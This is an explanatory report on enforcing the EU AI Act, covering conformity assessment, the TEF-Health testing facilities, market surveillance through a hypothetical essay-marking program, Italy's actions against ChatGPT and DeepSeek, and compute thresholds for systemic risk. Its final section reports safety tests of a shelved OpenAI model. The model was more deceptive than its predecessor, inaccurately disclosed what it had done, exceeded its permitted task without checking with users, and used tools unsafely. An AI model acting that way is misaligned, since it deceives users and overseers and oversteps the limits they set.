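Article 46 lets a market surveillance authority allow a particular high-risk system onto its national market before the conformity assessment is complete. The authority needs exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and can grant permission only for a limited period while the assessment continues.

The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's requirements before the procedure for establishing this is finished, so in practice it would have to judge more quickly and on less evidence. It must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If a member state objects or the Commission has doubts, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. If it was not, the authority must withdraw it.

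In an emergency, the police or civil protection services can start even sooner. Suppose a bomb explodes at a railway station and the police believe the attacker is about to strike again. They could search the station's footage with an unassessed face-recognition system, as long as they ask for permission during the search or without undue delay afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard everything the system produced.

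Deleting a list of matches does not undo an arrest that the police have already made because of it. That risk may be acceptable when lives are in immediate danger. The safeguard depends on how strictly authorities interpret "exceptional", which outsiders may find hard to check because the duty to inform the Commission and other member states does not cover sensitive operational data.

### Whether the procedure matches the risk

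Annex VII is the Act's own procedure for outside assessment. If AI is part of a product such as a lift or a medical device, the provider instead follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own name, compared these procedures. They argue that the choice of procedure follows the older product laws and neglects the risks that AI adds.

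Under the Act, AI in these products is high-risk only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment. Most of these laws predate the AI Act, and their drafters generally did not consider how AI might make a product more dangerous. Some waive the assessment for unrelated reasons. Medical-device law waives it for most custom-made devices, so Jacobs and colleagues read the rules as meaning that custom-made diagnostic software can fall outside the high-risk rules even if its mistakes could kill a patient.

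They also doubt that the older procedures can detect some of the ways AI fails. For certain toys, an outside body examines a specimen and the manufacturer then ensures that the rest match it. This works for a product that stays the same after it leaves the factory, but an AI system may continue to learn or behave in ways its developer did not foresee. Jacobs and colleagues therefore want assessors to examine how the company handles such changes and to keep checking over time. Annex VII largely meets both conditions, but they find closely similar procedures only in the laws on lifts and cableways.

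The amendments of July 2026 address much of this second criticism. Jacobs and colleagues were responding to the Commission's proposal, which added a review of the company's quality management system but removed the provisions on testing the AI itself. The adopted Article 43(3) includes both, as well as periodic audits. It does not resolve their complaint about which products count as high-risk, and it confirms that a manufacturer need not choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

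Defenders of this approach can reply that the danger of AI in a product depends largely on the product. Software that controls a lift door is dangerous because the door can crush someone, and an assessor who knows lifts is well placed to judge that danger. A separate AI assessment would cost the manufacturer more and could produce a conflicting result. Lawmakers can also amend a product law when AI changes the risks. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that this has happened with the EU's machinery law, which requires an outside assessment when self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function.

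This is a convincing reason to let the same assessor examine the product and its AI, but a less convincing one for letting the older law decide whether an outsider examines the AI at all. When lawmakers exempted custom-made medical devices, they were not deciding how to regulate diagnostic AI. Lawmakers could close such gaps one law at a time, but in most of the other laws Jacobs and colleagues found no provision comparable to the one for machinery.

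Article 43(1), which sets the procedure for the stadium software, borrows an idea from older product laws, some of which let manufacturers avoid an outside check if they follow harmonised standards. That is reasonable when the standard settles the difficult questions, for instance by specifying how much weight a part must bear. If the accuracy standard for AI lets the provider choose the acceptable error rate, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, the stadium firm could set its own limit on false alerts and approve its own software. The firm might need a certificate in early 2028 but not a year later, even if the software still flagged 40 innocent people at every match.

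## A medical AI product at a European testing facility

A company that makes software for reading medical scans can have outsiders test it long before a notified body assesses it. The EU co-funds four networks of laboratories, hospitals and other sites for such tests, known as Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs). The medical network, TEF-Health, can measure how many tumours the software misses and advise the company on what to improve, but it cannot approve the software or keep it off the market. For most diagnostic AI, a notified body makes that decision under EU medical device law.

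### Four facilities for developers

The facilities opened in June 2023 with an event in Copenhagen. Carter reported in *Europe Union Launches Four AI Testing and Experimentation Centres* that the Commission, more than half of the member states and 128 partner organisations were backing them with about €220 million. Each facility has a budget of €40 million to €60 million. According to the European Commission, half of this comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, and the rest from other public money or the partners' own resources. The facilities have sites in 16 member states.

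| Facility | Field | What developers can test |
|---|---|---|
| agrifoodTEF | Farming and food | AI and robots for agriculture and food production |
| AI-MATTERS | Manufacturing | AI and industrial robots in realistic production conditions |
| CitCom.ai | Cities | AI for energy, transport and urban services |
| TEF-Health | Healthcare | AI and robots for hospitals and other care settings |

The facilities are for products nearly ready for sale, roughly from prototypes that work in realistic conditions to finished systems. Futurium's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* argues that start-ups often get stuck at this stage because realistic test sites and regulatory advice are scarce and expensive. TEF-Health has a budget of €60 million and 52 partners in ten countries, including university hospitals and state-designated testing organisations.

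There are few published figures on how much the facilities are used. The European Commission's main page about them gives their budgets but not the number of developers they have served. In June 2026, TEF-Health listed eleven success stories, two of them about the same company. A Portuguese call for applicants had a target of 100 products or pilots and was to close once TEF-Health had selected that many, or on 29 May 2026 at the latest. These figures do not show whether the facilities have been worth the money.

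### A cancer-scan developer at TEF-Health

TEF-Health's first customer was Median Technologies, a French company with about 230 employees. Median's eyonis software uses AI to help doctors find and diagnose cancer on scans. According to TEF-Health, Median wanted to improve its development process before the EU's AI rules arrived, and it qualified for a discount. The work went to LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory.

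Median supplied material describing how it developed and evaluated its AI, such as design documents, a risk analysis and an evaluation plan. LNE checked this material for gaps and prepared questions about them. It then met the development team in sessions that resembled a certification audit, using questions adapted from a standard for AI development processes that LNE had published in 2021. It then wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of the process.

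LNE did not measure how accurately eyonis detected cancer. A sound process makes serious mistakes less likely, but a company can document its work carefully and still produce software that misses tumours. Someone has to run the software on scans whose correct answer is known to find out how often it misses tumours.

### Measuring how well the software works

TEF-Health also sells such tests. Its *AI Imaging Lab* describes a service at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden for AI that reads CT, MRI, ultrasound and other images. The laboratory can use public data, its own data or data it obtains by agreement. It checks the quality of the labels, runs the model and compares the results with those of other models. A typical project takes four to six weeks and ends with an evaluation and feedback report. LNE offers a similar test that takes about two months and also examines the quality of the test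 data.

Suppose a firm's software found 95% of the cancers in scans from the hospital that supplied its training data. An outside laboratory then tries it on 1,000 scans from other hospitals, with these invented results:

| | Newer scanners | Older scanners | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans with cancer | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Cancers found | 29 (97%) | 16 (80%) | 45 (90%) |
| Scans without cancer | 570 | 380 | 950 |
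| False alarms | 38 (7%) | 57 (15%) | 95 (10%) |

The software performs much worse on images from older scanners, which the firm could not have discovered with data from one modern hospital. The laboratory should also report how uncertain this finding is, because with only 20 cancers in the older-scanner group, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 92%. The firm could collect more scans from older machines, retrain the software or restrict its intended use to newer machines.

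The price depends on the partner. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), a brochure for its Belgian services, lists an AI performance evaluation by the research centre Multitel at €1,000 to €1,300 a day, or €700 to €1,000 for companies that qualify for the reduced price. Twenty days of work would cost €14,000 to €26,000. Another Belgian partner charges €175 an hour at full price, and some customers may pay nothing.

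A developer may also have to compete for a place. The selection criteria on Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health* page include a feasible timeline, experience with health data and a significant unmet medical need. A rejected applicant can have its product tested elsewhere and sell it if it complies with the law.

### What the report is worth

A company can use a report from TEF-Health as evidence when it applies for certification, but the report does not create a presumption of conformity. A notified body can rely on the figures, ask for more or have the software tested again.

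In *AI Act compliance for health AI*, TEF-Health matches 123 of its services to Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and 39 to Article 43, on conformity assessment. These services can help a company prepare, but they cannot settle whether finding 80% of cancers on older scanners is "appropriate" under Article 15 because, as with the hiring tool, the Act sets no figure.

Testing at a facility could bring one small legal advantage. Under Article 42, a system is presumed to meet one of the Act's data requirements if its provider trained and tested it on data reflecting the setting where customers will use it. Scans from several European hospitals could help a company show that its data meets this condition. The presumption would depend on the data rather than on which facility ran the test, and it would not cover accuracy.

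An unfavourable report does not keep a product off the market either. The AI Act does not require the facility to send its findings to an authority. The provider's technical documentation must contain all its test reports, so leaving out a bad one would be hard to justify, but a notified body might never learn that it existed.

### Who decides

The French notified body GMED later decided whether Median could sell eyonis LCS, its lung-cancer screening product, in Europe. Median applied for European certification on 30 June 2025, after completing two studies intended to support approval (Median Technologies, 2025). In March 2026, it announced that GMED had certified its quality management system under ISO 13485, the international standard for medical-device companies (Median Technologies, 2026). HLTH's *Median Technologies’ eyonis® LCS Receives CE Marking Following FDA Clearance* (2026) reports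 that GMED then certified the product itself, which allowed Median to sell it across the European Economic Area as a device in class IIb, the second-highest of the four main risk classes.

GMED made that decision under the Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act's requirements for such products do not apply until 2 August 2028, so the certificate is not evidence that eyonis LCS meets them. Median can keep selling the product after that date under the exemption for older products.

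From August 2028, the notified body for a new scan reader will have to check the product against both sets of rules in one procedure. It will still examine whether the product is safe and works for its medical purpose. Under the amended Article 43(3), it must also check requirements such as representative data, automatic logs and human oversight. It can demand further tests and see the training data, much as it could for the stadium software.

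The notified body needs to understand AI as well as medical devices. The new list of codes in Annex XIV has one code for AI under the Medical Device Regulation and another for AI that processes images, so a body's designation can show whether it covers both. To avoid a shortage of notified bodies, Article 43(3) lets existing device bodies assess AI if an authority has already checked their independence and competence under device law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

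According to a recital in the European Union's amending regulation, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the requirements start to apply. But the article sets no end date. A body still waiting for its designation in August 2028 therefore could not be sure it was allowed to certify a scan reader.

### Why a scanner and a factory robot follow different rules

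Lawmakers moved machinery largely out of the AI Act in July 2026 but left medical devices in. An AI system that reads hospital scans remains under Section A of Annex I, so the Act's high-risk requirements apply to it directly. Factory robots are now under Section B, and the Commission must add AI requirements for them to the machinery law by August 2028. Those requirements must reflect the Act's rules, including those on data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and incident reports. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

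The European Parliament's position of March 2026, described in IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* (2026), would have moved all the products in Section A, including medical devices, to Section B. The final law moved only machinery. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), written for the device industry, MedTech Europe attributes the machinery exemption to pressure from Germany and complains that medical technology did not get the same treatment. The association wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law alone.

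The industry's main complaint is duplication. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that the machinery change saves a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. That figure comes from a technology trade association that lobbies for the industry, and it does not transfer directly to medical devices. A device company will not need two conformity assessments, because Article 43(3) combines them, but it may still have to document similar risks under two laws, which is a real cost for a small company.

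To reduce that overlap, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal or better protection. It may not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has also proposed a broader change to device law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) says this change would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI. Companies therefore cannot yet be sure which AI requirements a notified body will apply in 2028.

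### Sandboxes, real-world tests and laboratories for authorities

The AI Act creates three other arrangements for testing AI, and people sometimes confuse them with the facilities.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Who can stop a test | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox (Article 57) | A national authority, or the AI Office for some systems it supervises | The authority running the sandbox | Each member state must have one running by 2 August 2027 |
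| Real-world test (Article 60) | The provider, alone or with a customer such as a hospital | The provider or the market surveillance authority | Available in law, and extended to medical devices in July 2026 |
| Union AI testing support structure (Article 84) | A body designated by the Commission | The authority that asked for help; the structure only tests and advises | The Commission must designate at least one, but the Act sets no deadline |

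A company can choose to join a regulatory sandbox, where it develops or tests a product under an authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed. A scan-reading firm might use one to ask how to describe monthly retraining in its documentation. The authority can suspend the test, or end the firm's participation, if it finds a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce. *The Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of sandbox from a purely technical one, where engineers test a product without a regulator. A TEF can provide the technical testing for a regulatory sandbox.

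At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what the tests found. Notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up their assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the Act, this report carries more weight than a TEF report, but it is still not a certificate. Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that it also creates no presumption of conformity, so a company may prefer to follow harmonised standards once they exist.

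Sources differ on whether a sandbox can relax the rules. Buscemi and colleagues think authorities may let companies postpone some duties, such as documentation. Ahern thinks authorities have no such power, and the text of the Act supports her. The Act protects participants from fines if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but gives them no general exemption, and they remain liable for any harm they cause.

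Lawmakers postponed the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. Ahern reviewed the member states' preparations in June 2025 and warned that their different approaches could lead companies to look for the most convenient sandbox. The AI Office may also open a sandbox, but the maker of a scan reader could not normally use it, because national authorities supervise AI in medical devices.

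Real-world testing under Article 60 takes place outside a sandbox. If the scan-reading firm wants to try its software on patients at two hospitals, it must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the firm may begin unless national law requires explicit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Patients must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to disregard or reverse the software's recommendations.

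If a serious incident occurs, the firm must report it. It must also reduce the risk immediately or else suspend or end the test. Under Article 76, the authority can also order changes to the test or stop it. Medical-device law on clinical studies still applies, so approval under the AI Act alone may not be enough. For machinery and other products in Section B, a new Article 60a allows similar tests only in member states that set up a framework for them.

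The support structures under Article 84 work for public authorities. If doctors complained that a scan reader on sale missed tumours in scans from older machines, the market surveillance authority might lack the data or expertise to check. It could ask a support structure to test the software, then decide for itself whether to act. It is uncertain whether the Commission had designated any such structure by December 2026. The July amendments did not change Article 84.

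### Can a paid helper be a fair judge?

TEF-Health promises small companies "faster time-to-market" in its brochure and offers them both testing and help with certification. Its partners earn fees from the companies whose products they examine. A laboratory that depends on satisfied customers might hesitate to report that a product is not good enough.

The conflict is greater when the same laboratory improves a model and then evaluates it. Multitel's price list includes both services, and TEF-Health tells customers of the Karolinska laboratory that a project can cover "development, evaluation, or both". A laboratory that chose the training method may be slow to notice its flaws. The AI Act bars notified bodies from helping to develop the systems they assess, but that rule does not apply to a TEF.

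The facilities, however, were not asked to act as judges. A draft of the AI Act, quoted by the University of Žilina, described their role as "technical and scientific support to providers and notified bodies". Companies may be more open about a product's faults with an adviser than with an examiner who can refuse a certificate. A flattering report is also of little use to a company if the notified body later repeats the test and finds the problem.

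This reply is legally correct. The facility cannot put a weak product on the market, and the notified body has the power to check the facility's results. In practice, the two roles are harder to separate. TEF-Health says that it draws on the expertise of notified bodies, and its roadmap for 2026 and 2027 includes links with them and a model certification process. GMED, which certified eyonis LCS, is a subsidiary of LNE, the laboratory that had earlier reviewed Median's development process. The adviser and the certifier therefore belonged to the same group, although this does not show that the review influenced the certificate.

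The report may also reach people who cannot repeat the test. TEF-Health suggests that companies can use the Karolinska evaluation to attract investors, and a hospital might read a good result as a form of approval. Each report should therefore state whether the laboratory helped to develop the product, who chose the test data and what the customer paid. A notified body should ask for the same information before it relies on the figures.

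## A system found dangerous after it is on sale

A hypothetical company sells a program that marks essays in school-leaving exams. The company assessed the program itself, as the developer of the hiring tool did, and added the CE marking in 2028. By the summer of 2029, exam boards in three member states use it. Teachers in one of them notice that pupils who speak another language at home fail more often than they did under human examiners. Pupils who fail can lose a university place.

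Even though the program has a CE marking, the national market surveillance authority can order the company to correct it, and can ban it if the company doesn't. The authority first has to learn of the problem and investigate it.

### How the authority finds out

Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act, including a pupil or a teachers' union, can complain to the authority. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 sets no deadline for a reply. Under Article 86, a pupil can also ask the exam board to explain what part the program played in her mark. One explanation is unlikely to reveal a pattern, so pupils or teachers would have to compare cases.

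The company must monitor how the program performs after sale and report serious incidents under Article 73. The Act counts four kinds of harm as serious incidents:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Only the third is likely to fit the exam program. Hundreds of wrong marks would count only if they also broke rules such as the EU's rules against ethnic discrimination. The company makes that legal judgement about its own product before any authority sees the evidence. If it attributes the failures to weak essays, it will conclude that it has nothing to report.

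If the company recognises an incident, it normally has 15 days to report it. The limit is ten days after a death and two days when an infringement is "widespread", which might apply here because the program is used in several countries. The company must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the program in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures.

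### What the authority can examine

Under Article 79, the authority must evaluate the program once it has "sufficient reason" to think the program endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not specify how much evidence is sufficient. A complaint from one parent probably isn't enough, but a school's records of several years of results might be.

The company must give the authority full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and test data. Suppose the documentation reports that the program wrongly fails 6% of the essays that deserve to pass. The authority takes 1,000 essays that two experienced examiners have both passed, and runs them through the program:

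| | Local language at home | Another language at home | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays that both examiners passed | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Essays that the program failed | 24 (3%) | 36 (18%) | 60 (6%) |

The company's figure was correct, but the company had never compared the two groups. The training data contain very few essays by pupils who speak another language at home, so the authority can argue that the data did not meet Article 10's requirement to be sufficiently representative.

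Access to the source code is harder to get. According to Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, the authority must make a reasoned request, need the code to assess conformity, and have already exhausted tests based on the company's data and documents or found them insufficient. This will rarely matter for the exam program, because the authority can measure the error rates without reading any code. If the authority wants to know why the program marks these essays down, the numerical values the program learned in training would probably be more useful than the code, but Article 74 mentions only source code.

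An equality body can obtain the documents through the authority and, if they are not enough, ask the authority to organise a technical test. If the company built the program on another firm's general-purpose model and the authority cannot get the information it needs about that model, the authority can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

Article 79 sets no deadline for the evaluation itself. An authority with no one who can test software could therefore take a year over it, and the exam boards could keep using the program in the meantime.

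### Fifteen working days to correct it

If the authority finds a breach, it must promptly require the company to correct the program, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less if a product law sets a shorter limit.

Three weeks is not enough time to collect thousands of new essays, retrain the program and test it again. The company could instead change the instructions so that a human examiner rereads every essay the program fails. This would catch all 60 wrongly failed essays in the test, but not the essays that passed with a lower grade than they deserved. The authority would have to decide whether this partial remedy is adequate. The company's corrective action must cover every copy it has supplied in the EU.

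If the company does not take adequate action in time, the authority must impose provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict the program on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal alone would do little here because the exam boards already have the program, so the authority would need to have it disabled.

Article 79 does not require anyone to correct marks that pupils have already received. Pupils depend on the exam board's appeals procedure or the national courts for that.

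### When another country objects

The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of its provisional measures. They then have three months to object. If nobody does, the measures are deemed justified, and the other national authorities must restrict the program on their markets too.

Suppose the authority bans the program on 1 March 2030 and notifies the others the same day. In May, the country where the company is based objects, arguing that human examiners are just as inconsistent. Under Article 81, the Commission must consult the authority and the company and decide by 1 September, six months after the notification. If it upholds the ban, every member state must restrict the program; otherwise, the country that imposed the ban must lift it.

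Until the Commission decides, the ban applies only in the first country. Authorities elsewhere can open their own cases, but if they wait, the same program will mark pupils' exams in the other two countries in June 2030.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports a serious incident | 15 days, 10 days or 2 days, depending on the incident |
| Authority takes measures after the report | 7 days |
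| Authority evaluates the program | None |
| Company corrects, withdraws or recalls it | At most 15 working days |
| Other authorities or the Commission object to a ban | 3 months from notification |
| Commission decides on the objection | 6 months from notification |

If the authority acts because a system breaks one of the Act's prohibitions, the last two limits shrink to 30 and 60 days.

If other countries could not object, a government could use a safety finding to keep out a foreign competitor, and companies would face different bans in each country. But the delay harms pupils in the countries that wait. The Act could have reduced this harm by requiring the other authorities to warn their exam boards as soon as they received the notification.

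Sometimes the fault lies in a harmonised standard that the company followed. The authority must say so in its notification, and if the Commission agrees, it starts a separate procedure against the standard. This can matter more than the original case, because other companies may have relied on the same standard.

### A program that complies and still does harm

The exam company might have a better defence if it had trained the program on representative data, tested it on both groups of pupils, and stated in the instructions that it wrongly fails 18% of good essays by pupils who speak another language at home. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so the authority might struggle to prove a breach.

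Under Article 82, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require measures that remove the danger. It must first consult the national body that protects fundamental rights. The Commission then decides whether the measures are justified, but without the six-month limit that applies to disputes under Article 81. Article 82 does not mention withdrawal or recall, so an authority that wanted to remove a compliant system completely would probably have to rely on the EU's general law on market surveillance.

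Article 82 lets an authority act against an AI system even if it complies with the Act. A company that followed every rule and still lost its product could fairly complain, but the rules leave the most important limits to the company. If compliance were a complete defence, the company's own choice of an acceptable error rate would also bind the authority. Article 82 therefore matters more for AI than it would for a product whose standard already specifies how safe it has to be.

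### A program that its provider declared harmless

A company can also avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that they do not apply. Suppose a second firm registers its program as a tool that only improves the wording of feedback a teacher has already written, but the program also suggests a mark, which most teachers accept.

Article 80 lets the authority check that classification against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the program is high-risk after all, the firm must make it meet all the requirements by a deadline the authority sets. The limit of 15 working days does not apply at this stage, which makes sense because the firm may never have carried out a conformity assessment. If the firm misses the deadline, the authority can fine it and can ban the program, as it can under Article 79.

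The firm also faces a fine if it misclassified the program to avoid the rules. The authority would need evidence of intent, such as an internal email about the cost of compliance. A firm that made an honest mistake and corrects it on time may not be fined, so the worst likely result of an optimistic classification is having to do the compliance work later.

The exam company would have a stronger defence if it had first sold its program in November 2027, because the exemption for older products would then cover it. Article 111, as worded, exempts such systems from almost the whole Act until their design changes significantly, so the authority probably could not use Articles 79 or 82 against the program. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which would normally include state exam boards.

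### The fines

Article 99 caps fines at either a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover. The higher cap applies to large companies, and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies.

| Breach | Upper limit in Article 99 | Small firm, turnover €5 million | Large firm, turnover €10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €350,000 | €700 million |
| Provider's duties for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €150,000 | €300 million |
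| False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €50,000 | €100 million |

The exam company would therefore risk a fine of at most €150,000 for its untested program, far below the headline figure of €15 million. The same applies to the firm of forty people that sells the hiring tool. A ban would probably cost either of them more than the fine. When setting the fine, the authority considers how many people the breach affected, whether it was intentional and whether the company reported it.

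Member states write the detailed rules on penalties and decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. A state exam board that ignored warnings about the program might face a fine in one country but not in another.

### When the AI Office takes over

The national authority could not open a case against the exam company if the company, or another firm in its group, had also developed the underlying model. The AI Office would then be the only supervisor. The exceptions in Article 75 cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as systems supplied by police forces, border authorities and certain financial institutions. They do not cover education. The exam boards would still answer to the national authority for how they use the program.

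If teachers complained to the national authority, the authority could send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office must respond within four months, but only to say whether it intends to act. It can also open an investigation on its own initiative or after a direct complaint. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions new online tools for complaints and whistleblowers.

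The European Union's amending regulation allows AI Office officials investigating a company to enter its business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can order the company to explain its system and to keep all relevant data. The Commission can impose a penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company resists an inspection or ignores an order.

The rest of the procedure may be slower than the national one. The AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings before it decides, and it can accept binding promises instead of finding a breach. If it orders a correction, the company gets "a reasonable period" to make it, compared with at most 15 working days under the national procedure in Article 79. The AI Office must notify a country's authority before banning a system there, but the authority cannot veto the ban.

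In November 2025, the Commission proposed to organise tests of such systems before they go on sale. The final text kept a limited version of this proposal. Notified bodies test the systems on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays them directly. If a body performs badly, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately.

These tests cover only systems that already need an outside assessment, so an exam program from one of the largest AI companies would still reach schools based on the company's own declaration that it complies with the Act.

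### Which countries have an authority

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June, nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, twelve had partly done so or had a proposal, and six had designated no one, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

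Progress since then has been modest. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report, reports that 16 countries were late as of November. Ten of them had taken only provisional decisions, and six had chosen no authority. The count is uncertain because the summary lists Hungary among the six, while artificialintelligenceact.eu cites a Hungarian decree that appointed a minister as the authority. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the late countries.

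Countries also organise enforcement differently. In *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, Orlando José Cabas Arráiz (2026) recorded 41 market surveillance authorities in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. About two-thirds of the countries spread the work over existing regulators. Ireland, for example, has designated 15 bodies. A financial supervisor already understands credit scoring, but it is less clear which existing regulator understands essay marking.

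Neither overview gives staff numbers, and no reliable total for the EU appears to exist. Article 70 requires "adequate" technical, financial and human resources but sets no minimum, so a country can have an authority that is unable to test an exam program on 1,000 essays. The Commission must report on these authorities' resources by 2 August 2028, eight months after the rules for exam programs begin to apply.

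Some governments would rather leave supervision to the EU. The Commission has criticised Estonia for its delay in setting up a supervision framework, and ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework* quotes the responsible minister, Liisa Pakosta, as favouring central supervision at EU level. A central authority could hire specialists that a small country cannot afford, but it would also need people who can mark essays in Estonian to judge the exam program.

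The surveillance procedures have applied since August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For now, authorities can use the procedures mainly against prohibited practices and breaches of the transparency rules. The closest precedents for removing an AI product from a national market come from privacy law.

### How Italy acted against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) calls this an emergency ban. The Garante acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it did not have to show that ChatGPT was an unsafe product. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about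 four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

The Garante moved even faster against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. It asked the companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected, and they replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante found this inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, two days after announcing its questions. Such an order is difficult to enforce against companies with no office or assets in the EU. It is unclear whether any court has reviewed the DeepSeek order.

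The Garante took much longer to reach its final decision on ChatGPT. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a public awareness campaign. It had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

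The court ruled only on jurisdiction. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court never examined the alleged infringements, so the judgment neither clears OpenAI nor confirms the Garante's findings. The judgment concerned the 2024 fine, not the 2023 emergency order, which had already had its effect almost three years before the judgment.

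A national authority using the AI Act could lose a case in the same way. If it banned the exam program, a court could overturn the ban after finding that the exam company belonged to the same group as the model's developer, even if the program had unfairly failed thousands of pupils. If the developer bought the exam company during an investigation, the case would appear to pass to the AI Office. Article 75 has no rule on whether the AI Office could continue from the national authority's findings or would have to start again.

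## A frontier model before release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model it had planned to release in October through ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The model had not met the company's own standards in safety tests. OpenAI made this decision itself, and if it had judged the results good enough, EU law would not have required it to wait for any authority's approval.

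### What OpenAI's tests showed

Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

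Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. However, it had improved at sustaining its effort when a task became difficult. The two results may be connected, because a model that keeps trying when blocked finishes more work but is also more likely to find a way round a restriction.

Outsiders cannot judge how far the model fell short. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but their names and scores are not public. The press accounts mention no order from an authority, and OpenAI cancelled a major launch the day before its developer conference, so a company's own tests can evidently stop a product. A company that feared losing customers to a rival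 might have interpreted the same results more leniently.

### When a model counts as a systemic risk

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to those with systemic risk. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as addition or multiplication. In July 2025, this threshold covered every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025).

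Engineers often estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that a model learns, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

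6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

The model's training computation is 20% above the threshold. Training it on 8 trillion tokens would have taken 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. But the Act counts all the computation that goes into the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. If these took another 10^24 operations, the model trained on 8 trillion tokens would also cross the threshold.

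The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since it plans its training in advance, it may know this before the model exists, which is the main advantage of a threshold based on computation. The disadvantage is that computation does not measure danger. A company with a more efficient method could build an equally dangerous model with less computation, so the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

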